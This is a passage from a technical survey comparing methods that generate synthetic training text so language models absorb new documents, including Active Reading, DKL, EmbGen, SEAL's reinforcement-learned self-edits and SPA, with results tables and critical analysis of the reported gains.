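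They compared these versions with simpler methods on two tests. SimpleWikiQA has 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, and FinanceBench covers companies' financial filings. Each generated dataset had roughly 4 billion words. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, and a language model graded its answers.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
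| Original documents | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

On SimpleWikiQA, the trained model did as well without the documents as the original model did with them. That score is low partly because the original model isn't good at using documents; a 70-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions scored 90.6% with them. Across all FinanceBench questions, including those that need calculations, models trained with Active Reading scored at most 26.8%, compared with 44.4% for the original model with the documents.

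Missing answers don't explain why the other methods did worse than Active Reading. Lin and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that each method's text contained the answers to most of them after 75 pieces had been generated per document. The question-answer data covered the most answers but produced lower accuracy than Active Reading.

Lin and colleagues measured how many word sequences the generated texts about each document shared, and found the least overlap in text from Active Reading. They think this variety explains why accuracy with Active Reading kept improving up to 4 billion words, while accuracy with paraphrases and question-answer pairs levelled off. This is plausible but unproven, because Active Reading also changes the length, format and content of the training text. An experiment that varied only the overlap would be a better test.

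A larger generator didn't produce better training text for the smaller model. The 8-billion-weight model scored 66.3% after training on its own text and 62.3% after training on text from a 70-billion-weight model. The larger model also did better with its own text, scoring 77.1% instead of 71.5%. Text from a model of the same size may suit the learner's existing knowledge. EntiGraph's results with GPT-4 and Llama suggest that a stronger generator can help, but it doesn't seem to help reliably.

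Lin and colleagues also applied Active Reading to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-weight model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, the larger test that SimpleWikiQA is drawn from, up from 7.3%, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights scored 17.1%. The method helped much less with commonly asked facts, raising accuracy on Natural Questions from 29.0% to 31.2%.

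### Questions compared with implications

Some facts are useful only if the model can apply them. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) tests this with 75 invented news items about mathematics, programming, scientific discoveries, records and current events, each with five multiple-choice questions. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. In one question, the model must work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

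Park and colleagues call their approach System-2 fine-tuning. They compared paraphrases, implications and Self-QA, in which the model writes questions about the news and then answers them in a separate conversation with the news in the prompt. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights on the models' own output.

Self-QA gave the highest and most stable accuracy. In mathematics and programming, the larger models came close to the accuracy they had with the news in the prompt. Implications also helped a 14-billion-weight model considerably, but paraphrases helped little. A paraphrase of the addiplication item only restates the formula. A generated question can ask for the addiplication of 2 and 5, and its answer, 35, shows the model how to use the formula.

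Park and colleagues found that putting the news before each question in the training data almost eliminated the benefit of training on the answers. When the formula is in the context, the model can already predict "35", so the loss is small and the weights change little. The researchers call this "contextual shadowing" and suggest that it could also affect training on textbooks, where a definition usually comes before the passages that use it.

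Park and colleagues also trained each model on the questions that every other model had written. Success required both a capable question writer and a capable learner, and neither fully made up for weakness in the other. A strong model could still outperform a weak one after training on the weak model's questions.

Question-answer pairs have an advantage in these experiments because the tests also consist of questions. Lin and colleagues note that EntiGraph scored below generated question-answer pairs in Yang and colleagues' own comparison, although Yang and colleagues wanted knowledge that didn't depend on one kind of task. Active Reading, however, beat question-answer pairs on both of Lin and colleagues' tests. Questions therefore look like a good choice for a small amount of text, and more varied documents seem to become worthwhile as the amount grows. The Synthetic Mixed Training recipe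 uses both because they were found to complement each other.

### When the generator makes things up

A generator can add false statements, and the model then learns them along with the true ones. Yang and colleagues checked 150 sentences from EntiGraph's output by hand. About half were subjective, and almost all of the others were true. But GPT-4 wrote the sentences, and the source articles were fairly easy to understand. Yang and colleagues warn that a complex research paper could lead to more errors.

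Llama 2 7B made many more errors. Akyürek and colleagues examined 100 of the implications and contradictions it generated for CREAK and judged 74 of them valid. The double-check removed 20 of the 26 invalid statements, but also 47 of the 74 valid ones. Of the 33 statements that remained, 27 (82%) were valid.

Errors can be hard to separate from helpful additions because both can come from the generator's background knowledge. For MQuAKE, Akyürek and colleagues judged 78% of the ordinary implications plausible, but only 30% followed strictly from the update. One update linked the basketball player Chauncey Billups with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, and the model concluded that he was born in Finland, which the update doesn't say. When the prompt asked for related facts first, a third of the statements drew on outside knowledge and fewer were plausible, yet that version gave higher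 accuracy than ordinary implications with ten updates.

The simplest precaution against invented facts is to prohibit them in the prompt. For paraphrases, Lin and colleagues instruct the generator to include every entity, date and place and to add nothing. Their prompt for applying a study strategy has no such restriction, so the generated text can vary more but can also contain more invented facts.

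Another option is to train the generator to stay close to its source. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, do this for pretraining text using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. To earn the faithfulness reward, a rewrite must match the source in meaning and structure and be no more than 1.25 times as long. If the generator changes the format, for example by turning a passage into questions, a small model judges whether the result is faithful. Its judgments matched a larger model's labels 95% of the time, so some errors will still get through.

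A model can learn wrong answers from training text even when every statement in the text is true. *DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi et al., 2026) describes an article on the short-term and long-term risks of AI. The generator wrote several questions about the short-term risk and only one about the long-term risk. Models trained on such questions often gave the short-term risk when asked about the long-term one, sometimes even when the prompt included the correct passage. Checking each sentence against the source wouldn't reveal this problem, because it comes from how often each fact appears.

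### Original documents or more questions?

Decoupled Knowledge Learning (DKL) trains on the complete documents, so it doesn't rely on generated questions to cover everything. It adds only enough question-answer pairs to equal half the documents' length in words. However, training on plain documents can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. Companies usually create that ability by further training a base model, which only continues text, to produce an instruct model.

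Bhushan and colleagues therefore train a LoRA adapter on the base model and then add it to the instruct model:

θ* = θ_I + αΔ.

Here θ_I is the instruct model's weights, and Δ is the changes learned from the documents. The researchers choose α, between 0.25 and 1, by checking accuracy on separate questions. They also train the base model with the instruct model's token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens), because the two versions may represent some tokens differently. On one technical manual, this substitution improved closed-book accuracy by only about one point.

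On that manual, DKL raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 53.7% to 73.8%. PA-RAG, which generates about 20 times as much text, reached 64.2%. On ten QuALITY articles, DKL raised accuracy from 17.6% to 25.8%, while PA-RAG lowered it to 10.8%. PA-RAG is meant to be used with retrieval, so a closed-book test puts it at a disadvantage. Bhushan and colleagues also didn't compare DKL with EntiGraph or Active Reading at the scale where those methods work well.

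DKL still depends heavily on the questions. When it used questions from only the first three chapters of the manual, accuracy on those chapters was 79.2%, compared with 52.8% without any questions. On the other two chapters, accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 66.0%. Bhushan and colleagues present this as evidence that partial coverage is enough, but the uncovered chapters benefited little. DKL also needs access to the base model, which developers don't always release, and the best α varies with the data.

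*EmbGen* (Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on generated questions, which are meant to connect different documents, whereas EntiGraph's entity pairs always come from the same article. EmbGen extracts entities and their descriptions from the whole collection, merges duplicates and prompts the generator to resolve contradictions between descriptions. It then converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings, and uses the embeddings to form small groups within larger clusters. By default, 60% of the questions draw on one group, 30% on two groups from the same cluster and 10% on groups from different clusters.

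Lenin and colleagues compared EmbGen with three other methods, using Llama 3 8B and 250 questions per collection of documents. On 20 articles about the United States, EmbGen got 58 answers right with 5 million tokens of training text, while InstructLab, a method that organises its questions with a human-made taxonomy, got 70. With 20 million tokens, EmbGen got 72 and InstructLab got 70. EmbGen had its largest relative advantage on ten unrelated Wikipedia articles, where it got 17 right with 20 million tokens and InstructLab got 9. The difference is eight questions, which Lenin and colleagues describe as an 88.9% improvement, and both models missed more than 90% of the test.

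They also tried six versions of EmbGen and reported whichever scored best on each test. With its default settings and 20 million tokens, EmbGen got 9 right on the unrelated articles, the same as InstructLab. The experiment with 5 million tokens provides better evidence that connecting different topics helps, since the default version got 18 right and a version without questions across clusters got 5. On 20 articles about European cities, which are much more alike, removing those questions made almost no difference with 5 million tokens and slightly improved accuracy with 20 million.

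## How does SEAL train a model to write its own training data?

SEAL uses the trained model's score to train the generator that writes the training data. With a method such as EntiGraph, a person chooses the prompt and may change it after a poor score, but the generator stays the same. Zweiger and colleagues at MIT released SEAL in June 2025 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

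In SEAL, one model both writes the training data, which Zweiger and colleagues call a self-edit, and learns from it. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on one self-edit and tests the updated model. An outer loop uses reinforcement learning based on the test scores to train the model to write better self-edits.

A self-edit can also specify training settings. The researchers tested this on ARC puzzles, which involve finding the rule behind a few coloured grids. A model with 1 billion weights chose its own settings and ways of altering the example grids. Reinforcement learning raised the share of successful self-edits from 20% to 72.5% on eight puzzles that the researchers had selected as solvable by this kind of training. In the experiments on documents, the researchers fixed the settings and the model wrote only text.

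### One passage through both loops

Take the invented passage about the Calder Bridge again, and suppose it comes with five questions, such as who engineered the bridge and what destroyed its eastern span. During training, SEAL would handle it like this:

1. The model reads the passage and a request for a list of its implications, direct or indirect. It writes five lists independently, with enough randomness that they differ.
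2. A program splits one list at the line breaks. Each line becomes a short training document, and the passage itself is another.
3. The program trains a new LoRA adapter on these documents with the ordinary next-token loss. It makes ten passes and updates the adapter after every document, so a list of ten lines plus the passage gives 110 updates.
4. The model, with its adapter, answers the five questions without the passage, and GPT-4.1 marks the answers.
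5. The program discards the adapter and repeats steps 3 and 4 twice with different random seeds, which change chance details of the training. It averages the three scores.
6. Once all five lists have a score, the program keeps the best one. The outer loop later trains the model to produce that list when it sees that passage.

The scores might look like this:

| List | Correct answers out of five, in three runs | Average | Reward |
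|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 2 | 47% | 0 |
| B | 3, 4, 3 | 67% | 1 |
| C | 2, 2, 1 | 33% | 0 |
| D | 4, 3, 2 | 60% | 0 |
| E | 1, 2, 2 | 33% | 0 |

If only the first run had counted, list D would have won. Averaging three runs makes a lucky win less likely but doesn't rule it out, since B and D differ by one answer out of fifteen. D still gets the same reward as C and E.

The outer loop aims to teach the model how to write useful lists, rather than facts about the bridge. In step 6 the prompt contains the passage and the model has to produce the list, so it practises turning a passage into that kind of list. MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes the model as memorising its best study sheet, but during training the program discards the adapter that holds what was memorised. The adapter matters later, when someone wants the model to learn a new passage.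 The model then writes a list and trains on it, without any questions or competing candidate lists.

### What the outer loop optimises

Let C be a passage, τ its questions, θ the model's weights and SE a self-edit. The inner loop turns θ into new weights θ′ by fine-tuning on SE, and the score of θ′ on τ determines the reward r(SE, τ, θ). The outer loop tries to minimise

L(θ) = −E[r(SE, τ, θ)],

where the average E runs over the passages in the training set and over the self-edits that a model with weights θ would write for each one. Minimising L means maximising the average reward.

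In the general form of SEAL, the reward is 1 if fine-tuning on the self-edit improves the model's performance on the questions and 0 if it doesn't. For documents, Zweiger and colleagues give the 1 only to the best of the five candidates. Every passage therefore produces exactly one rewarded self-edit, even if that self-edit hardly helped, whereas the general rule could reward all five for an easy passage and none for a hard one.

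To reduce L by gradient descent, the program needs to know how the average reward changes when θ changes. The weights affect it in two ways, because they determine both what the model writes and where the fine-tuning starts. The gradient therefore has two terms:

∇E[r] = E[r ∇log p(SE | C)] + E[∇r].

Here p(SE | C) is the probability that the model writes SE after reading C. Updating the weights along the r ∇log p term makes rewarded self-edits more probable. The ∇r term measures how the reward for the same self-edit would change if the model's weights were slightly different. Computing it would require differentiating through about a hundred fine-tuning updates and then through GPT-4.1's yes-or-no verdicts, which don't change smoothly with the weights.

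Zweiger and colleagues drop the ∇r term by treating the reward as a fixed number, an approximation known as a stop-gradient. SEAL therefore directly trains the model to write more useful lists but doesn't directly train it to learn more from a given list.

With N passages and M self-edits for each, the estimate of the remaining gradient is

∇L ≈ −(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ∇log p(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ).

Self-edits with a reward of 0 drop out of this sum, and each self-edit with a reward of 1 contributes the gradient of −log p(SE | C). The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so −log p(SE | C) is the next-token loss summed over the self-edit's tokens. Following the gradient therefore amounts to fine-tuning the model only on the self-edits with a reward of 1.

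Zweiger and colleagues adopted an existing algorithm, ReST-EM, which alternates between two steps. In the E-step, the model writes samples and the program scores them. In the M-step, the model trains on the successful ones. With five lists for each of 50 passages, the model writes 250 lists and trains on 50 of them.

Fine-tuning on the winning lists matches the gradient exactly only for the first update of a round. After that, the weights differ from those that generated the lists, so further training on the same winners only approximates the gradient. The algorithm also never directly makes a bad list less probable. Losing lists have no effect on training, whether they were close runners-up or full of errors that ruined the model's answers. They become less probable only because the winners become more probable.

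### Why the program can't reuse old self-edits

SEAL's rewards can become outdated as the model changes, whereas in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a correct solution remains correct. Suppose a list that names Ines Moran as the bridge's engineer raises the model's score from two correct answers to four. After a round of outer-loop training changes the model's weights, the same list might raise the score only to three, so the stored result may not be accurate for the updated model.

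Zweiger and colleagues define the state of the learning problem as the pair (C, θ), although the model's prompt contains only C because billions of weights won't fit in it. Since θ changes between rounds, they generate new self-edits in every round and score them by fine-tuning the current model, which is called on-policy learning. SEAL therefore needs a lot of compute, because the fine-tuning runs from one round can't supply rewards for the next.

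Besides ReST-EM, Zweiger and colleagues tried Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), two common methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. GRPO compares each output's reward with the average for its group, then makes the better outputs more probable and the worse ones less so. PPO limits how far each update can shift the probabilities. The researchers found training unstable with both methods and dropped them, but they did not publish measurements of the instability or identify its cause.

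Noisy rewards may have contributed, though this is a guess. With five questions per passage, one changed answer moves a run's score by 20 percentage points, and GRPO responds to every candidate's score, not only the winner's. The problem may not be permanent. Jyothish Pari, one of SEAL's two lead authors, suggested trying GRPO in future experiments when he spoke to VentureBeat for *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) already uses GRPO on SQuAD, though for an easier purpose. It rewards the model for answering questions correctly after it has trained on the passages, so each reward requires only a graded answer, not a separate fine-tuning run.

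### 750 fine-tuning runs per round

The document experiments use Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba with about 7 billion weights. In each round, Zweiger and colleagues took 50 passages from SQuAD's training set, had the model write five self-edits for each passage, and ran the inner loop on each self-edit with three seeds. These 750 inner loops took about 6 hours on two Nvidia H100 processors.

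The M-step was small by comparison. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the 50 winning lists for two passes in batches of ten, or about ten updates. They ran two rounds, so in total SEAL's reinforcement learning on documents used about 1,500 fine-tuning runs to select 100 examples and roughly 20 updates to train on them.

Calculating the reward takes nearly all of the compute. Other kinds of reinforcement learning can often score an output by running a model once or by matching a pattern in the answer. SEAL has to fine-tune and test a model for each self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. The number of these inner loops is the product of passages, candidates and seeds. With 100 passages, ten candidates per passage and three seeds, each round would require 3,000 inner loops, or about 24 hours on the same two processors.

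Once trained, a SEAL model no longer needs the search, but it still needs a fine-tuning run for each new passage or batch of passages. Pari told VentureBeat that updating weights while a model is in use would need new systems infrastructure. Most services run one fixed copy of a model for many users, and SEAL would require them to store and load different adapters or keep changing the shared copy.

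### Results on single passages

For the final test, Zweiger and colleagues used 200 passages from SQuAD's evaluation set, with a total of 974 questions. None of these passages had appeared in the reinforcement learning, though some of their topics had. They trained a separate adapter for each passage, tested it on that passage's questions, and used GPT-4.1 to grade the answers.

| Training text | Accuracy without the passage |
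|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| Passage | 33.5% |
| Passage and self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Passage and self-edits, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

SEAL raised accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over the floor. This net improvement equals about 21% of the questions the model had been missing (a normalised gain of 0.143/0.673). MIT News reports an improvement of nearly 15 percent, which is right only if it means percentage points, because the improvement relative to the starting score is 44%. The model still missed more than half of the questions, even though each adapter had to hold only one short passage.

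About half of the rise in accuracy came from reinforcement learning. Training on the passage added 0.8 points, and adding the model's own self-edits, before any reinforcement learning, added another 6.2. The first round of reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 43.7% and the second to 47.0%, with diminishing returns after that.

Zweiger and colleagues think the model quickly settled on breaking passages into simple facts. In their example, its lists become longer and more detailed from round to round, though they note the change is sometimes subtler. Length alone could explain part of the improvement, since they found that asking for longer lists also raises accuracy.

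The introduction to the June 2025 paper emphasises that SEAL's data outperformed GPT-4.1's. The difference is 0.7 points, or about seven questions out of 974. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for SEAL is

√(0.47 × 0.53/974) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points. A different set of 974 similar questions could easily have changed the score by more than the whole lead.

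That calculation considers SEAL's score alone, and comparing the two versions on the same questions can be more precise. Even if one version had been right and the other wrong on only one question in ten, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.0 point, which is larger than the lead. Random variation in fine-tuning adds uncertainty, as does the model's tendency to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. The two scores are best read as a tie. The 7.3-point gain from reinforcement learning is about 71 questions, too many to attribute to the choice of questions.

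A tie with GPT-4.1 is a good result for a much smaller model, but a narrower one than some accounts suggest. MIT News writes that SEAL enabled a small model to outperform much larger ones. In this experiment, however, GPT-4.1 only wrote study material, and the same Qwen model learned from it and answered the questions. GPT-4.1 also had only the plain request for implications to work from, while SEAL's generator had two rounds of feedback on what helped Qwen.

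To make the comparison fairer, the researchers removed the opening lines that GPT-4.1 often wrote, such as "Sure, here is the list of implications", so that Qwen wouldn't train on them.

### Two sets of results for 200 passages

Training a separate adapter for each passage makes self-edits easy to compare, but someone with a collection of documents would usually want one model that can answer questions about all of them. Zweiger and colleagues therefore also trained a single model on all 200 passages together and tested it on all 974 questions. The model wrote five self-edits for each passage, and this time each complete list served as one training document.

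In the June 2025 version of the paper, training on the passages alone gave 32.2% accuracy, slightly below the model's score before training. Adding self-edits that the model wrote before reinforcement learning gave 41.0%, adding implications written by GPT-4.1 gave 39.4%, and adding self-edits that the model wrote after reinforcement learning (SEAL) gave 43.8%.

A revised version of the paper, in circulation by October 2025, reportedly has much higher scores and the opposite order:

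| Generator | June 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 43.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% | 59.4% |

Both revised figures appear in SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a short web summary of the research. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also gives 58.2% for SEAL's setting of 200 passages with five self-edits each, so that number is fairly secure. Only the web summary supports the 59.4% for GPT-4.1. The single-passage results seem unchanged, because SLT Creative and VentureBeat, both writing about the revision, still give 47.0%.

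The higher scores probably come from a different training method. In the June version of SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on the 200 passages. *Knowledge is Not Enough* adopts the best settings reported for SEAL, and for 200 passages it trains all of the model's weights. It also lists a run with 2,067 passages, which the June version doesn't have. If the revision did switch from an adapter to full fine-tuning, the switch raised scores far more than the choice of generator did. SEAL's score rose by 14.4 points between versions and GPT-4.1's by 20.0, while the two generators were never more than 4.4 points apart.

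Neither version shows clearly which generator is better. SEAL's 4.4-point lead in the June version is borderline, at about twice the standard error of a difference between two independent scores. GPT-4.1's lead in the revised version is 1.2 points, or about 12 questions, which is well within the noise. These figures and the single-passage results suggest that SEAL's data is about as useful to Qwen as GPT-4.1's, and that the ranking can change with the training settings.

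The revised scores also weaken the June version's explanation for why SEAL scored lower with 200 passages together (43.8%) than with one at a time (47.0%). Zweiger and colleagues had suggested that updates for different passages interfered with one another, but the revised score on 200 passages is 58.2%. Interference may still lower the score somewhat, but with enough trainable weights and five self-edits per passage instead of one, the model can evidently learn 200 passages together better than the small adapters learned them one at a time.

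The size of the benefit from reinforcement learning is less certain with many passages. In the June version, reinforcement learning added 2.8 points to the score for untrained self-edits, compared with 7.3 points on single passages. Zweiger and colleagues conclude that the skill carries over to larger collections, which is consistent with the scores, although most of the advantage disappeared. Five lists per passage already provide more variety than one, even when an untrained model writes them, so better-written lists may add less.

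The revision also includes experiments with models of different sizes. Pari told VentureBeat that larger models were better at adapting themselves, and compared them to students whose study techniques improve over time, but the article gives no figures. A larger model could score higher because it writes better self-edits, learns more from the same text or knew more of the answers at the start. Swapping self-edits between a large and a small model would help to separate the first two explanations. SEAL allows this in principle, since Zweiger and colleagues point out that one model could write self-edits for another and be rewarded for the other's improvement.

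### The supply of questions

SEAL can calculate a reward only for passages that come with questions and reference answers. SQuAD includes these, but company manuals and new research papers usually lack them. Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from extending the reinforcement learning to ordinary collections of text.

Tang and colleagues object more broadly that someone training a model on documents may not yet know what people will use it for, so there may be no suitable test for calculating a reward. They prefer methods that work from the documents alone.

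The requirement applies only to the outer loop. The two rounds used at most 100 passages with about five questions each, or about 500 questions in total. An organisation could write that many for a sample of its documents, then have the trained model write self-edits for the rest without questions. This would work only if the skill transfers from the sample to the other documents, and the evidence for transfer is limited to new SQuAD passages. Pari told VentureBeat that the team had not tested transfer to entirely new domains or to other model architectures.

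The skill may not transfer completely to other kinds of documents. Many of SQuAD's answers are names, dates and places, so a list that states such facts plainly will score higher more often than one that explains how an argument works. A model trained this way might write good self-edits for an encyclopedia but poor ones for a legal judgment. Repeating the reinforcement learning for each kind of document would address this, but Tang and colleagues think it would take too much computation.

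Zweiger and colleagues suggest having the model write its own questions while the passage is still in its prompt. The same model would then write both the training data and the test questions. If it left the 1954 flood out of its list of implications of the bridge passage, it might also leave it out of the questions, and the omission would not lower its score. If it misread the passage and recorded a wrong reference answer, the outer loop would favour lists that repeat the mistake. Using a different model to write the questions and checking a sample by hand would reduce both risks.

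## Does reinforcement learning add anything that a better prompt or more text would not?

SEAL's main experiment used one request, for a list of implications. In an appendix, Zweiger and colleagues repeated the single-passage experiment with four other requests: a long list of implications, a very long list, a few different rewrites of the passage, and questions and answers. The model went through two rounds of reinforcement learning with each request.

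| Request | No reinforcement learning | One round | Two rounds | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 7.3 |
| Long list | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 2.5 |
| Very long list | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% | 7.1 |
| Rewrites | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% | 6.2 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% | 11.4 |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt raised accuracy by 9.6 points. Two rounds of reinforcement learning with the original prompt raised it by less. The untrained model also scored slightly higher with the long list or with rewrites than SEAL did after training (47.0%). A lead of about two points on 974 questions could be chance. But even equal accuracy would count against SEAL's standard setup, because changing a prompt takes almost no effort and the training took about 1,500 fine-tuning runs.

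### Length, format and training

The prompts for the ordinary and long lists differ by one word, so comparing them gives the cleanest test of length. The untrained model scored 39.7% with the ordinary list. Asking for a long list instead added 9.6 points, and training with the ordinary list added 7.3. If these gains were independent, a trained model asked for a long list would score 56.6%. It scored 51.8%, so the two gains overlap by almost five points. Reinforcement learning probably taught the model, among other things, to write more, which fits the longer self-edits that Zweiger and colleagues saw after training. They write that training added roughly 6 to 11 points with every request, but their figure for the long list is 2.5.

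Longer lists didn't always help. Before training, the very long list scored 4.3 points below the long one, but training removed that gap. The model may have initially run out of useful implications and begun to repeat itself or make things up.

The effect of format is harder to separate from that of length, because several rewrites of a passage also add up to a lot of text. Rewrites began 9.7 points ahead of the ordinary list and finished 8.6 ahead, so training did not make up for a weaker prompt. The question-and-answer format started lowest, gained the most and was still improving in the second round.

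Reinforcement learning does add something in this experiment. It raised accuracy to 55.6%, from 49.4% with the best of five prompts without it, a difference of about 60 questions. But five prompts are a small sample of what a person could write, and the choice of prompt can matter much more than training. Cheong and colleagues explain that the model received the passage with no request in the SEAL configuration that left accuracy at only 13.8%.

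### Seven prompts and far more text

The SEAL experiments generate very little text, at most five self-edits per passage. Tang and colleagues tested the effect of generating much more. Their method, SPA (Scaling Prompt-engineered Augmentation), uses seven fixed prompts based on research into how people learn. The generator has to explain key concepts, make a mind map, list implications, write questions that require critical thinking, write a case study, write a discussion between two readers, and explain the text as a teacher would. Each prompt supplies an equal share of the training text. SPA uses no reinforcement learning and needs no questions about the documents.

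Tang and colleagues tested SPA on SEAL's 200 SQuAD passages, with Qwen2.5-7B as both generator and learner. They report 58.2% accuracy with SEAL's five samples per passage and 70.74% with 27, but they don't make clear whether SEAL or SPA generated the 27. Some of the increase may come from a change in grading. The 58.2% matches SEAL's published score, for which GPT-4.1 judged the model's whole output. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only the first paragraph of each output, because base models often answer a question and then keep writing. In one case the model correctly answered "1981", then wrote and answered a new question about the oil crisis, and the judge marked the whole output wrong.

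They then generated up to 3,200 samples per passage, a total of 120 million tokens, or about 600,000 for each passage of roughly 150 tokens. At this size they compared several methods, giving each the same number of training tokens and grading them the same way.

| Training text | Accuracy without the passages |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| SEAL | 74.2% |
| Paraphrases | 86.9% |
| Questions and answers | 89.6% |
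| Active Reading | 90.3% |
| SPA | 91.3% |
| None, but with the passage in the prompt | 91.4% |

SPA came within about one question of the ceiling. SEAL finished 17 points behind it and also well behind plain paraphrases. SEAL led at the smallest text budgets, but SPA overtook it by about 27 samples per passage, or roughly a million tokens in total. SEAL's accuracy then levelled off while SPA's and Active Reading's kept rising.

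The choice of prompts seems to matter less than the amount of text. SPA's lead over Active Reading is about ten questions. With 22 million tokens, all seven prompts gave 87.7% accuracy, while the implications and critical-thinking prompts alone gave 88.2%. Dropping prompts one after another moved accuracy up and down by as much as three points with no clear pattern, which suggests that small differences between prompt sets are mostly noise.

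One of these smaller runs is the strongest evidence against SEAL's reinforcement learning. The untrained model, using only the implications prompt, which is worded almost exactly like SEAL's, generated 22 million tokens and reached 85.5%. SEAL's trained generator reached 74.2% with more than five times as much text. Training the generator therefore appears to have made its output less useful when there is plenty of text. SEAL's rewrite prompt, which had given the highest accuracy after training, might have produced a better result, but Tang and colleagues did not use it for the comparison.

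Their other two tests included no method based on reinforcement learning, but they show that simple prompts can compete with more elaborate ones. On QuALITY, with 455 million tokens, SPA scored 57.0%, EntiGraph 56.2% and Active Reading 51.8%. SPA used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that costs about a fiftieth as much to use as EntiGraph's generator, GPT-4 Turbo. To see why Active Reading scored lower, Tang and colleagues tested its study strategies one at a time on five articles. Many barely improved the model, and some made it worse. On MultiHop-RAG, whose questions combine facts from several articles, Qwen scored 86.6% with SPA, 85.4% with EntiGraph and 83.3% with Active Reading.

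Good prompts have limits too. SPA's prompts for base models forbid facts that the text doesn't mention. In a published example, the generator was given a short passage about a Fresno neighbourhood and still added that Fresno is California's fifth-largest city.

### Why a trained generator repeats itself

SEAL scores each self-edit separately, so its reward does not favour a list that differs from the others. This is reasonable if each passage will get only one list, but when a passage will get thousands, near-copies of a good list add little, and a worse list could be more valuable if it covers a fact the others neglect.

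Tang and colleagues tested for this narrowing, which they call diversity collapse. For each of five passages, they collected 105 generated texts per method, cut each text to 100 words and compressed them together with gzip, which shrinks repetitive text more. SEAL's texts shrank by a factor of 19.2, compared with 9.0 for questions and answers, 5.1 for paraphrases, 4.4 for SPA and 4.2 for Active Reading. SEAL's texts also had the most repetitive sentence structures.

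SEAL's output is repetitive by these figures, but they don't measure how much of the repetition comes from reinforcement learning. Lists of implications may be repetitive anyway, and the comparison doesn't include the same generator before training. Training is still a likely cause, given the 85.5% from the untrained implications prompt. Diversity can't be the only thing that matters, because questions and answers were more repetitive than paraphrases but gave higher accuracy.

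Cheong and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when they let their model, Qwen3-8B, design its own prompts. The model wrote templates, each consisting of an instruction for creating training text and a set of fine-tuning settings. In every round it proposed five templates and applied each one three times to each of 50 passages, which produced 750 self-edits. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the two best templates for each passage and on the text written with them.

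In one version of the experiment, the model could carry lessons from one round to the next only through its weights. In the other, its prompt also included an archive that showed the two best and two worst templates so far, with their scores. The archive started with templates from SEAL, including its rewrite and long-list prompts. For comparison, Cheong and colleagues also trained the model with two of SEAL's fixed prompts. They tested each version on 200 other passages.

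| Template | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL's implications prompt | 20.3% | 26.3% | 23.9% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| SEAL's rewrite prompt | 50.3% | 46.9% | 45.6% | 43.6% | 40.7% |
| Model's own, no archive | 26.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Model's own, with archive | 4.4% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 37.7% | 36.5% |

The model's own templates peaked at 45.1%, below the 50.3% that the human-written rewrite prompt gave with no training. Without the archive, four rounds of training changed accuracy by 2.4 points, within the margin of error. The templates in that version converged on metaphors (such as comparing a concept to a gear in a machine), "if... then" statements and paradoxes, which are unlikely to help with questions about names and dates.

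The archive helped, but it did so through the prompt. The 4.4% came from a template with too high a learning rate, and the archive's record of similar failures let the model avoid that mistake in later rounds. The later templates asked for paraphrases in several formats followed by implications, which is close to combining the two human-written prompts at the top of the archive. None of the model's templates displaced those two. By the fourth round, the five templates it proposed were almost identical (a text similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a complete match). Each test score also depends on a single template that the model wrote for all 200 passages, so the peak may be partly luck.

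The steady fall with the rewrite prompt is the opposite of the result in SEAL's experiments. Cheong and colleagues left the original passage out of the training data so that any improvement would have to come from the generated text. They suggest that the passage may have kept SEAL's training stable. They also noticed that the rewrites got shorter from round to round, perhaps because short rewrites contain fewer errors and so won more often, even though they left out facts. Several other differences from SEAL's experiments could also have contributed to the decline. Cheong and colleagues used a newer model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, kept two winners per passage instead of one, and reused settings that Zweiger and colleagues had tuned for Qwen2.5.

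### Training the model to use what it has learned

Reinforcement learning can also improve how a model answers from its weights, without changing the text it trains on. *Knowledge is Not Enough* does this with Parametric Skill Transfer (PaST), which teaches a model to recall new facts using one set of documents, then adds that skill to a model trained on different documents.

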